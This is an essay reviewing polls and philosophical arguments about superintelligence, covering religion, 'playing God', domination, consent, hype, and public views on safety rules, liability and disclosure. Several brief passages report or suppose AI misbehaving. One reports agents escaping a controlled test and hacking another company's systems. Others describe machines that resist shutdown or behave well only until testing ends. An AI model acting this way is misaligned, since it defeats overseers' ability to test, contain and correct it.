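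Only *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) asked about something close to superintelligence. It surveyed 159 Americans about the technological singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. On average, they were fairly positive about AI (4.79 on a seven-point scale) but less positive about the singularity. Their fear of it averaged 3.38 out of 5, and they agreed more with statements about its bad consequences (3.67) than about its good ones (3.01).

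More religious participants expected worse consequences, but the correlation was only 0.21, explaining about 4% of the variation. They were not significantly more afraid, but the correlation for fear was 0.15, just below the threshold for significance in a sample of 159, so the difference between the two results means very little. Because 45% of participants said they were not at all religious, any effect of religion was also harder to find.

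If the thought of a godlike machine were a major source of fear, one might expect religion to matter more than this. But the study did not measure aversion to playing God, which nonreligious people can share. Its questions about fear mentioned AI becoming uncontrollable and the danger to future generations, which can worry people of any religion or none.

### Objections that benefits would not change

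People who object to a godlike machine on principle would presumably keep objecting even if the machine turned out to be useful. Psychologists call this kind of objection a moral conviction. Researchers had already found that many opponents of genetically modified food object in this way.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies of attitudes to four uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said their views would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. Someone who condemned one use on moral grounds was likely to condemn the others, and a single underlying tendency best explained participants' attitudes to all four. The details of each use therefore seem to have mattered less than a general feeling about AI. The researchers concluded that many opponents start from a moral intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

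A majority of opponents can be a minority of the whole sample. If 30% of a sample opposed some use of AI and 60% of those opponents would not change their minds, only 18% of the sample would have a firm moral objection. The studies also covered particular uses of AI rather than building superintelligence, which draws much more opposition. The extra opponents could have moral convictions, or they could be mainly worried about safety and willing to accept good evidence.

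An answer that sounds like a moral conviction can also have other causes. Some people may refuse to imagine beneficial AI because they don't believe it could ever exist. A reader commenting on nablatheta's polls pointed out that people sometimes answer "no" to a hypothetical question when they mean that it is impossible. Others may accept that AI would be beneficial overall but expect the benefits to go to someone else. An illustrator whose work a company has copied without permission might oppose AI image generators however useful they became, but that moral objection is about fairness, not God.

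In the Future of Life Institute survey, 30% of Americans said that nobody should ever develop superintelligence. This is a rough upper limit on the share who object because the machine would be like a God. People who think this would have little reason to choose waiting for confirmation of safety instead, since that would not remove their objection. But the 30% must also include people who think superintelligence could never be safe and people with other moral objections, so the share who object for this reason is probably well below 30%, though we can't tell from the survey how far below.

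### People who welcome godlike AI

Comparing AI to a God is often a compliment. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues chose a metaphor for AI, then answered three questions about how much they trusted AI and five about whether they intended to use it. The few who compared AI to a God trusted it more than the others did and were more willing to use it.

This was still true after the researchers accounted for age, gender, race, how often people used AI, and how warm, competent and human-like their metaphor sounded. Of the 20 types of metaphor, God, brain and thief best predicted people's attitudes, and thief was associated with distrust. But adding all 20 types explained only about three percentage points more of the variation in trust than age, gender, race, date and AI use already did.

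People who compared AI to a God were less hostile to it than others were. They should have been more hostile if most people found a godlike machine offensive. This does not show that the comparison causes trust, since someone already impressed by ChatGPT may choose a flattering comparison. Cheng and colleagues worried that people might rely on AI too much if they thought of it as a God or a genie, and recommended describing it as a tool instead.

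People on social media also talk about godlike algorithms with affection. Singler (2020), in *Blessed by the algorithm*, collected 181 Twitter posts from 2014 to 2019 that used the title phrase. Musicians and video makers said it when a website recommended their work to a large audience, and a Lyft driver reportedly said it after a good day of fares. Some people thanked the "algorithm gods", and others complained that they had not been blessed. Most of this was joking, although Singler argues that jokes and sincere beliefs about algorithms can overlap. People can therefore use religious language about a machine without disapproving of it, but these posts don't measure how common disapproval is, because a search for "blessed" will mostly find people who are pleased.

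The Christian Post's *Survey* reports that 41% of likely voters aged 18 to 39 supported giving an advanced AI system authority to control public policymaking decisions. Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank, polled 1,496 of these voters. People would come close to obeying such a machine, which is part of what critics mean by a digital God. The poll left out older voters, its question did not compare the machine to a God, and some supporters may have been expressing disgust with politicians. Even so, 41% is a large minority to support something that a widespread taboo would rule out.

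The objection sometimes comes up without prompting. In one of the polls that Gao published as nablatheta, most respondents welcomed the idea of living forever. Among those who did not, one appealed to God and another asked how the world would cope with overpopulation. The religious reply was about humans escaping death, which fits the questionnaire's statement about leaving life and death to God, and not about how intelligent a machine should be.

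## Is "machines should not be a God" a good argument?

People who agree that no machine should be a God may have different reasons. At least four arguments lead to that view, and an objection that refutes one of them may not refute the others.

| Argument | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idolatry | Nobody should make a thing that will lead many people to give it the trust they owe to God. | Many people would give a superintelligence that trust. | Nobody should build one. |
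| Overreach | People should not create a power that they lack the wisdom to manage. | Developers lack the wisdom to manage a superintelligence. | They should not build one while that is so. |
| Domination | No agent should hold power over people that nobody can check. | A superintelligence, or whoever commanded it, would hold such power. | Nobody should build one. |
| Consent | A few people may not impose a grave and irreversible risk on everyone without their agreement. | Building a superintelligence would impose such a risk, and developers do not have that agreement. | They may not build one unless they get it. |

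Only the idolatry argument depends on a religious premise, which is that people owe God a trust they owe to nothing else. An atheist can accept every premise of the other three arguments, in which God is at most a comparison.

The overreach and consent arguments also allow for building superintelligence later, if developers become wise enough or the public agrees. They are closer to the view of the 34% of Americans in the Future of Life Institute survey who would wait for confirmation of safety than to that of the 30% who said "never".

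### Idolatry and the religious case

The Bible forbids worshipping things that people have made, and the Vatican applied this ban to AI in its January 2025 document *Antiqua et Nova*. The document warns that people who turn to AI as something greater than themselves risk creating a substitute for God. It adds that AI could be more seductive than the idols in the Psalms, because those had mouths but could not speak, and that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity.

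Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, to AI. *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, called for strong regulation and urged developers to put the common good before profit, according to the Associated Press article *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional framework*. In an address that the Vatican (2026) published in August, Leo quoted the encyclical's demand for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and added that no single ideology or interest should dictate the values built into AI. In a passage of the encyclical quoted by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Leo writes that the Church does not claim to have the final word on many specific questions and encourages honest debate among experts.

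On 30 October 2026 Leo spoke to AI scientists at a Vatican meeting organised jointly with the Future of Life Institute. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* lists the main points:

1. The future of AI is not predetermined.
2. Machines are tools and not persons.
3. People must never delegate certain decisions.
4. Intelligent technologies must serve the common good.
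5. Many of the ethical principles are already known, and the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

None of the five mentions worship, and none is a ban on superintelligence. Leo opposed legal personhood for machines on practical grounds, because it could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". He wanted human oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, such as putting someone on a target list. Mediafax's *Papa Leon al XIV-lea, avertisment privind inteligența artificială* reports that he also spoke of a human responsibility to reject dangerous uses of AI and warned against technology that serves only a privileged minority. Although these points come from a pope, a nonbeliever could accept nearly all of them, and they support the domination and consent arguments more than the idolatry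 argument.

Protestants have reached mixed conclusions. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles on AI that many evangelical leaders signed. It said no one should use technology to usurp the dominion over creation that God gave to humans. But it predicted that AI would surpass many human abilities, and said Christians need not fear this because nothing people create can thwart God's plan. If God is all-powerful, a machine cannot take God's place, even if many people treat it as though it had.

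Houston Christian University's *The View from the Valley* (2023) warns more about a rival faith. It quotes a description of "techno-faith" as a belief in the power of the human will to transform the world, and traces this ambition to René Descartes, who hoped knowledge would make people "the lords and masters of nature". The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters, by contrast, sees no place in Christian theology for the accusation of playing God, and would instead ask whether a technology helps people to love.

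Some evidence supports the second premise of the idolatry argument. Greg Epstein, writing in Nautilus, lists AI gods, an "AI Jesus" and robot priests among the products and ideas of the technology business. But very few Americans in the study by Cheng and colleagues compared AI to a God, and none of the published examples mentioned worship. Nobody knows how many people would revere a far more capable machine.

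A bigger problem is that the argument seems to rule out too much. People have given money, nations and political leaders the devotion that believers reserve for God, yet few theologians conclude that money should not exist. Religions usually tell people not to worship such things instead. A defender could answer that a machine that gives good advice at any hour, and that its makers have designed to please, might attract far more devotion than a silent object. This is a fair reply, but it mostly supports rules about how developers design and advertise such machines, since people would have much less reason to worship a superintelligence that did scientific research and never spoke to the public.

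A secular version of the argument is that people would trust the machine more than it deserves. This version is weak because a superintelligence might deserve a great deal of trust, at least on questions of fact. If the machine never gave bad advice, only someone who thinks that a certain kind of trust belongs to God alone could still object to it.

### Overreach

Philosophers usually discuss the overreach argument under the name "playing God", and many have dismissed it. A common objection is that if there is no God, nobody can take over God's role. Moti Mizrahi, in *How to Play the "Playing God" Card* (2020), replies that the argument needs only the *idea* of God. God is by definition all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, just as a triangle by definition has three sides, whether or not any triangles exist. Such a being could never lose control of a technology, fail to foresee its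 effects or misuse it. Humans can do all three, and they play God when they pretend they can't.

Mizrahi sets the argument out like this:

- We should not, morally speaking, play God.
- Using technology *T* amounts to playing God.
- Therefore we should not, morally speaking, use *T*.

Readers can test the second premise by asking whether *T* could get out of human control, whether it could have consequences that people do not foresee, and whether people could misuse or abuse it. The more of these are possible, the stronger the argument. Even all three together do not prove the conclusion, because further evidence can always outweigh the argument. The conclusion is also provisional: people should hold off until they better understand how the technology could go wrong.

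The answers also show which problem needs fixing. In Mizrahi's example of autonomous weapons, if people could lose control of the weapons but were unlikely to misuse them, the remedy would be better safety engineering. If people were likely to misuse the weapons but unlikely to lose control of them, the remedy would be laws against abuse.

The answer to all three questions seems to be yes for superintelligence. Alexandr Wang of Meta has warned that humanity could lose control of a machine "1,000 times smarter" than people, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Its makers would be unlikely to foresee all the plans of a machine that outthinks them, and a government or company could use it to crush opponents.

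Many ordinary technologies do nearly as badly on Mizrahi's questions. People can misuse a kitchen knife. The internet is beyond anyone's control, has had effects that nobody foresaw and has helped criminals, but most people would not conclude that its inventors should have stopped. These questions cover only whether something *could* happen. To distinguish the internet from superintelligence, one has to ask how likely each harm is and how bad it would be.

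That is ordinary risk assessment, and the philosopher John Weckert argues that talk of playing God adds nothing to it. Mizrahi answers that arguments from consequences are about causes and what serves a person's goals, while this one is about morality and how far humans fall short of God. His answer is not very convincing, because all three questions are about possible consequences. The comparison with God may still be a useful reminder to ask all three. An engineer might, for example, think only about control and forget about misuse.

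Superintelligence also fits the scheme poorly because Mizrahi compares the users of a technology with God, whereas a superintelligence would itself be closer to God than its makers are. A supporter could argue that people who lack foresight should build something with more of it. This would supply knowledge and power but not goodness, the third divine attribute, and a machine with knowledge and power alone could be more dangerous than one with none of the three.

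#### Earlier accusations

People have accused others of playing God many times before. The charge seems to have begun in medicine, with decisions about who would get scarce treatment, and then spread to genetic engineering, nanotechnology and plans to cool the climate (Simons, *Playing God*, 2022). Newspapers made it again in 2010, when the biologist Craig Venter's team produced the first synthetic genome. Critics also made it against in vitro fertilisation, to which millions of people now owe their lives. If the accusation was so often mistaken, there seems to be little reason to trust it now.

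The record is less reassuring than it looks because it leaves out the techniques that societies refused. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, so nobody knows how it would have turned out. Doctors could try in vitro fertilisation on a few patients and stop if it went badly, but developers may not get a second try with a machine that resists being switched off. No generation could look back on a technology that had wiped it out, so people would see a reassuring history whether or not such technologies were possible.

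#### The good that a superintelligence could do

Refusing to build a benign superintelligence could cost lives. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests that the usual warnings become more plausible when "save humanity" replaces "destroy humanity". AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a universal vaccine, and advanced AI might help to deflect an asteroid or limit climate change. Banning the technology to prevent a disaster could also rule out these benefits.

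A rough calculation shows how much this objection can establish. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that a benign superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, and that building it now carries a 10% risk of killing everyone. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the risk from AI over the next decade above 10%. Under these assumptions, a year's delay would lose 54 million lives on average (90% of 60 million), while each percentage point cut from the risk of extinction would save 80 million. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.7 points.

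So the benefits are a serious reason to build the machine eventually, but a weak reason to build it now if waiting would make it safer. The calculation counts only people alive today. Including future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, since extinction would prevent them from existing. But if the true risk were one in a million, no delay could reduce it enough to justify the deaths in the meantime. The Persuasion article dismisses the extinction scenario as a fantasy, so its argument and Hubinger's can both be sensible and still lead to opposite conclusions.

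### Boundaries that evidence cannot settle

Simons thinks Mizrahi's account is incomplete. If human weakness were the only problem, people should stop objecting once humans became wiser or more powerful, but it is unclear how much wiser they would need to be. The line between human and divine powers also keeps moving, because whatever people cannot yet do counts as a divine power until they learn to do it. Philosophers call this difficulty the God of the gaps.

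Simons interprets accusations of playing God as symbolic arguments. Every society depends on sharp distinctions where nature has only gradual ones. Dying is a process, for example, but someone has to be legally dead before a doctor can remove their heart or their family can hold a funeral. A creature doesn't become a person at an exact point either, but people have to decide who has rights. More knowledge would not settle these questions. Societies have mostly relied on religion to settle them, since people argue less over a boundary that doesn't seem to be a human choice.

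On this view, scientists play God when they take over religion's job and redraw such a boundary. They may cross it or erase it. When Venter's institute applied for patents on a synthetic organism, a campaign group complained that the institute had "breached a societal boundary". Other critics worried that the difference between living and manufactured things would lose its meaning.

Simons was writing mainly about synthetic biology, but the account also fits superintelligence well. A machine that talks, plans and outthinks its makers would be hard to classify as either a person or a thing. Leo's statement that machines are tools and not persons is a symbolic distinction of this kind. It lets people decide how to treat machines without a scientific theory of consciousness. The account may also explain why some opponents of AI told researchers that proof of its benefits would not change their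 minds, and why many people who score as averse to playing God are not religious.

But a good explanation of why people defend a boundary does not show that the boundary is good. Societies have drawn firm lines between free people and slaves, and between castes, and have called those lines sacred too. Simons accepts that people can criticise one distinction by appealing to another, as abolitionists did when they insisted that slaves were persons. He also does not regard accusations of playing God as decisive. Someone who objects to superintelligence on symbolic grounds therefore has to say what would go wrong if the line between people and machines blurred. Leo gave one answer, that nobody would be responsible for the harm.

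Simons also doubts that logical argument changes many minds here, and compares changing one's mind to religious conversion. Simons advises scientists who want acceptance to show how their work continues older practices, or to tell stories in which people live well with the new technology. Biologists who advertised "creation 2.0" should not have been surprised when people accused them of playing God. Musk's remark that humans are the gods of Tesla's robots invites the same accusation. A developer could follow Simons's advice and make superintelligence sound ordinary without making it any safer.

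### Domination

The domination argument applies even if the machine does nothing wrong. Philip Pettit, a political philosopher, defines domination as being subject to someone else's power to interfere as they please. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten but still depends on the master's goodwill and has no remedy if it runs out. People living under a benign superintelligence would be in a similar position. It might cure their diseases and leave them alone, but they could not remove it if it stopped being benign or if they no longer wanted it.

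For this reason, the promise of great benefits weakens this argument less than it weakens the overreach argument, but it still weakens it. Many people would accept a kindly master in exchange for an end to cancer, and a parent with a dying child might find it strange to refuse. Because freedom from domination is one good among several, the argument gives a strong reason against an unchecked superintelligence but does not rule out that some benefit could be large enough to justify one.

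Another objection is that people already live with powers they can barely check. A president with nuclear weapons could kill millions within an hour, and central bankers set interest rates without asking anyone. If the first premise ruled out all such powers, it would rule out most of modern government. But presidents need other people to carry out their orders, and they grow old and lose elections. A central bank depends on a law that parliament can repeal. These checks sometimes work badly, but a superintelligence that could outmanoeuvre every human institution would escape them.

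Building a superintelligence that always obeys, as a developer might propose, would address the fear of a machine nobody can control, but it would give the same power to whoever commands the machine. A company in that position could dominate everyone else. To avoid both outcomes, the machine would have to obey people who answer to others with the power to overrule them. Leo asked for something similar in October, when he called for standards and oversight that would let people examine and challenge decisions about AI, according to the Associated Press.

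The domination argument is therefore a good one against superintelligence built by a few competing companies, which is how developers are trying to build it. It is weaker against a machine that many countries controlled jointly, if such an arrangement could work. Wang seems to accept part of the reasoning, writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

### Consent

The argument from consent is the simplest of the four and perhaps the hardest to answer, because it does not depend on whether superintelligence would be good. Developers who risked everyone's life without their consent would wrong people even if the outcome was good, just as a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient does wrong even if the operation succeeds. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports that Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah conceded at the launch of *Magnifica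 Humanitas* that computer scientists cannot set the ethical limits of AI by themselves, since incentives such as ambition and competition influence them.

Taken literally, the first premise would give every person on Earth a veto, which would stop nearly all innovation. Nobody held a referendum on the car or the internet. But the premise covers only risks that are both grave and irreversible. The car was not such a risk, because it came in gradually and governments could license drivers, redesign roads and ban leaded petrol as the damage became clear. For the risks it does cover, the premise could require a fair public decision instead of unanimity. Governments already demand public approval before anyone builds a nuclear power station, which endangers far fewer people.

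Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it. Someone with an incurable disease might want developers to hurry, and a ban would override that wish. Delaying a possible cure is not quite equivalent to imposing the risks of superintelligence, since most people think it worse to endanger a stranger than to fail to rescue one. Still, the sick have a claim to be heard, so consent requires a procedure that counts both their wishes and those of more cautious people, without always favoring caution.

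The argument's main gap is that it leaves that procedure undefined. Polls suggest that developers do not currently have the American public's agreement, but a poll is not a vote, and most respondents had thought little about the subject. Americans also could not consent on behalf of Indians or Nigerians, who would face the same danger. Leo's call for international institutions is a partial answer. Until such institutions exist, the consent argument shows that developers lack permission, but not exactly who could give it.

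### Is the godlike language hype?

Some critics think people who argue about a digital God have fallen for marketing. James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema in December 2025, argues that talk of godlike machines helps the companies that might build them. Investors who believe a company is building humanity's last invention may stop asking when it will make a profit, and O'Sullivan thinks this explains why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. Executives who warn of catastrophe also make themselves look like the only people responsible enough to prevent it. O'Sullivan adds that such talk draws attention away from harms that companies could be held accountable for today.

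O'Sullivan is especially suspicious of forecasts that AGI will arrive in five to 20 years. Researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-20th century. A date that close justifies investment now, but it is far enough away that no one can check the promise yet. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* describes how the reasoning attracts money: if AGI could solve every other scientific problem, building it would be the only one that mattered.

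Geoff Shullenberger's Washington Post essay *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (2026) describes something closer to sincere belief. Shullenberger compares Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company SpaceXAI to feuding sects whose founders all pursue a "quasi-divine superintelligence". Technology companies used to sell means to other people's ends, but some of those who inspired today's developers came to see superintelligence as an end in itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, as a teenager, called its pursuit "the Interim Meaning of Life", though he later turned against building it. The Prospect article combines the two accounts, suggesting that the industry promoted a myth of its own genius so successfully that it now believes it.

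Believers and salespeople can use the same words, so language alone cannot show who is sincere. What people give up for their views is better evidence. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that companies were gambling with people's lives. Marketing does not easily explain either decision. Sincere people can still be wrong, as members of doomsday sects have often been.

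The critics' argument is weaker if they mean that nobody is really trying to build superintelligence. Meta has named a division after it. At the October meeting in the Vatican, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that leading developers were aiming at superhuman machines and that they admitted success could well kill everyone, as 24 Chasa reported. A company can exaggerate its chances of success and still spend billions of dollars on the attempt.

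Whether they can succeed is a separate question. In September, Newport (2026) wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody has any idea how to make such a machine, and that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough. Two months later, an Anthropic researcher announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude's help. Progress of this kind makes it harder to treat superintelligence as a fairy tale, though one proof does not amount to superintelligence. A forecast of "many, many" missing innovations now needs more support than it did.

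If Newport nevertheless turned out to be right, the overreach and domination arguments would be much weaker, since there would be no overwhelming power to mismanage or obey. The idolatry argument would still apply, because people can worship a machine that is not very intelligent. Part of the consent argument would also still apply, because a failed attempt to build superintelligence could do serious harm, as Newport's title suggests, and the public would not have agreed to that either. O'Sullivan, who thinks the godlike talk is a strategy for gaining power, similarly objects that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it and leave the decision to a small group of technologists.

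## What do people want developers to answer for?

Most Americans think AI companies have done too little to prevent serious harm, and polls find overwhelming support for safety tests and for rules set by someone outside the companies. Accountability means having to answer for one's decisions to someone who can check them and impose consequences. People could demand it before anyone builds superintelligence, before a developer releases a model, or after a model has hurt someone. Few pollsters have asked who should pay for harm, and apparently none has asked whether developers should have to report accidents.

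### Outside rules at the cost of speed

Ipsos questioned 1,277 American adults online for Reuters over four days ending on 20 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* gives the main results, which have a margin of error of 3 points:

- 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society.
- 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world.
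- 55% thought that slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13% a bad thing.
- 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, and 11% a positive one.
- Most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

The two figures of 73% come from separate questions, so at least 46% of respondents gave both answers. The poll was taken after AI researchers had issued public warnings, and 69% of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. That news may have increased the worry. However, the share who saw a negative effect on society had risen only 3 points since August, which could easily be chance. "Serious harm to society" is a broad phrase. A truck driver who expects to lose work and a person who expects human extinction could both say that the companies have not done enough to prevent it.

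Most Americans seem to want their country both to lead in AI and to have rules for it. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report a 2025 Gallup survey in which 79% of Americans said it was important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. In the same survey, 80% thought the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, so at least 59% held both views. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

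Gallup conducted the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness. The think tank had no obvious reason to exaggerate support for slower development, but the survey's wording may have raised that support. "Maintain" suggests that good rules already exist, and people who never think about superintelligence may still care about the security of their data.

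The Bullfinch Group surveyed 2,000 adults in September 2025, and the campaign group Demand Progress published the results as *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). In the survey, 54% preferred more government oversight of AI even if it meant slower progress, 23% preferred faster progress even if it meant less oversight, and 23% were unsure. A year later, 86% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University Poll supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed.

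All three pollsters asked people about giving up some speed for some safety, and support ranged from 54% to 86%. Support was lowest for more government and highest for independent standards. The polls also differed in date and sample, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But many Americans have little confidence in their government, so they may like a rule less when they are told the government would enforce it.

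People wanted rules well before the warnings of 2026. In July 2023, 56% of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% did not, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). In Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 68% supported regulation to protect public safety.

### Proof of safety before release

In the Bullfinch survey, 76% said AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them to the public, 12% said they should not, and 12% were unsure. In the published questionnaire, this question comes right after one that mentions AI developing biological weapons and blackmailing users. If respondents answered in that order, the earlier question may have made some of them more likely to support requiring proof.

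Verasight, a pollster that does not campaign on the issue, got an even higher figure. Its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 adults surveyed in June 2026 supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. The survey apparently had no "don't know" option for these rules, which may have raised both figures.

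Support is lower when a question mentions an alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that when 1,007 likely voters were asked that same month to choose between required and voluntary review, 65% chose required and 22% voluntary. The choice soon mattered in practice, because in September company leaders agreed with President Trump on voluntary measures that included outside safety assessments, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

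A duty to prove safety requires a developer to show that a product is safe before selling it, as drug companies already must. Without that duty, a regulator has to show that the product is dangerous before taking it off the market. Americans seem to like the comparison with drugs. In the Future of Life Institute survey, regulating AI like pharmaceuticals was the second most popular of the approaches that Bryson Gillette offered, behind only slow, heavily regulated development.

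Superintelligence would be much harder to test than a drug, because a machine that could outmanoeuvre people might behave well until the tests were over. The people who want proof may also disagree about what would count as proof.

A rule about release could also come too late. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. A law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered that test. Most voters do want some protection against a machine that escapes control. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute favours caution, but it is hard to think of a popular argument against an off switch.

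### Legal liability

Polls on liability, meaning a legal duty to pay for harm, are much rarer. The Bullfinch survey has the most direct question, and no later national poll seems to have repeated it. Respondents chose between two statements:

- 59% said people harmed by misleading, illegal or otherwise faulty recommendations from AI should be able to hold developers or deployers liable for damages.
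- 20% said Congress should protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, such as helping someone to build or use a biological or chemical weapon.
- 21% were unsure.

The choice was hardly fair to the companies, because the chemical weapon example made it harder to side with them. Their defenders would have chosen a different example, such as a small start-up facing a ruinous lawsuit over one wrong answer. The two statements also describe different harms. Someone might want a developer to pay for bad medical advice but blame a terrorist attack entirely on the terrorist, and neither statement expresses that view well. A fifth of the public still chose to protect the companies, which may be surprising.

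The result also doesn't show whether people think the developer should pay or the deployer, the business that uses the AI system. If a hospital buys a chatbot to advise patients, the first statement would allow a patient to sue the hospital, the developer or both. The statement also mentions only faulty recommendations, so the result doesn't show whether people would make a developer pay for harm that no reasonable precaution could have prevented.

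Many Americans would hold AI systems responsible too. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults online in October 2025. About 65% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems, which produce text, images and other content, should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, and 11% disagreed. Yet 42% agreed that these systems can do only what humans tell them to do, so at least 7% agreed with both statements.

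It is hard to know what people who hold a chatbot responsible mean, since a chatbot has no money to pay damages and would not suffer in prison. Some may have used the product's name to mean the company behind it, as people do when they blame an airline for a late flight. Others may have imagined a machine with a mind of its own. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, strong majorities of the public and AI researchers said an AI system with experiences of its own should be accountable for its actions. Taken literally, this view could help developers by letting them blame their machines. Pope Leo warned of this when he argued that legal personhood for machines would obscure human responsibility.

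Liability would be a weak safeguard against the worst outcomes of superintelligence. Courts award damages only after the harm, and the damages help only if there are survivors to receive them and the company can afford to pay. The threat of a lawsuit might make a developer more careful about a system that could crash a hospital network, but it adds little protection against human extinction, because no one would be alive to sue. People who fear extinction need a rule that applies before the harm occurs.

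### Disclosure

In the Verasight survey, 89% of respondents supported making AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 55% supported it strongly. Strong support was 63% among people aged 65 and over and 47% among those under 30. When Eom and colleagues asked people to choose five principles to guide AI research, transparency, safety and accountability were among the most common choices.

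But test results describe what a model did under conditions that its developer or an outside evaluator chose, while an incident report would describe what went wrong in practice, including things nobody had thought to test. No national poll seems to have included a question about whether companies should have to tell the public, or even a regulator, when a model escapes from a test or helps someone commit a crime, or about how quickly they should do so.

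The OpenAI case shows why disclosure matters. Neither OpenAI nor the company its agents hacked knew about the intrusion at first, and the public heard about it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. Most people would probably support a duty to report such events, given how many want to see test results. But publishing the details of a break-in could help criminals copy it, and respondents who thought of this might prefer a confidential report to a regulator. A useful poll would offer both public and confidential reporting as options.

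Companies already publish some information about how they manage AI, though a policy on preventing harm is much easier to publish than a list of the times it failed. JUST Capital (2026) chose topics based on the public's priorities, such as human oversight and harm prevention, and checked what 1,002 of the largest American companies disclose about them.

### A say in whether anyone builds it

Requiring developers to pass tests, follow rules and pay damages doesn't settle whether anyone should build superintelligence. According to the argument from consent, building it requires the public's agreement, but no major poll seems to have asked Americans whether they want a vote on whether to build it. Pollsters usually ask what the decision should be or which institution should make it.

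Most people prefer strict rules to a general ban. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 66% chose mandatory safety standards and 21% chose a ban on any system more powerful than today's. That ban would have covered every improved chatbot and medical model, so the result is consistent with the polls in which about two thirds opposed building superintelligence under present conditions.

People may also be more willing to ask developers to hold back than to let a government forbid the work. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with experiences of its own, and 31% disagreed. Only 31% supported a government ban on such systems, while 41% opposed one. Each respondent saw only half of the statements, so about 400 people answered each question, but the difference is still probably larger than chance would produce. Conscious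 AI is a different subject from superintelligence, but the same reluctance to support a ban could affect both.

Many people seem willing to give experts a large part in decisions about AI, while keeping a say for the public. When Eom and colleagues asked how future debate about AI policy should be divided, people on average gave 57% of it to science and 42% to the public's values.

### Whom people would let decide

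When polls ask people to choose between companies and the government as overseers, most usually choose the government, but there is less agreement when polls offer more options. In December 2025, Fox News gave 1,001 registered voters a choice of several overseers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey that asked 1,330 adults only whether the federal government or the states should take the lead.

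| Poll | Decision | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Whether and how to develop advanced AI | Scientific bodies and government regulators lead; AI companies come fourth |
| Gallup, 2025 | Who should write the rules | Government 54%; companies together 53%; each company 16% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Who should test AI before release | Independent experts 72%; government 48%; each company 37% |
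| Fox News, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Technology industry 28%; states 26%; Congress 24%; president 11% |
| Annenberg, spring 2026 | Who should lead on regulation | Federal government 52%; states 15%; not sure 33% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Who should lead on standards | Government 62%; companies 24% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Who has the final say in a dispute over safety | Government 49%; companies 16%; not sure 35% |

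In the Fox News poll, 61% of voters chose some part of the government, more than twice as many as chose the industry. The industry still ranked first, which makes the result look like an exception, because the poll split the government into three options. The poll also did not offer independent experts as an option, although most people in the Gallup survey preferred them as testers.

Gallup let people pick more than one answer, so its figures add up to more than 100%. Many apparently want both the government and the companies to help write the rules. Very few want each company to write its own.

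The Future of Life Institute survey comes closest to asking who should decide about superintelligence. For both expert-level and superhuman AI, the three most popular choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by technology companies. The question combined "whether and how" to develop the technology, so we can't tell from the answers whether people would let scientists settle the safety rules but keep the larger decision for elected politicians. No international scientific organisation currently has the power to stop a company from developing the technology.

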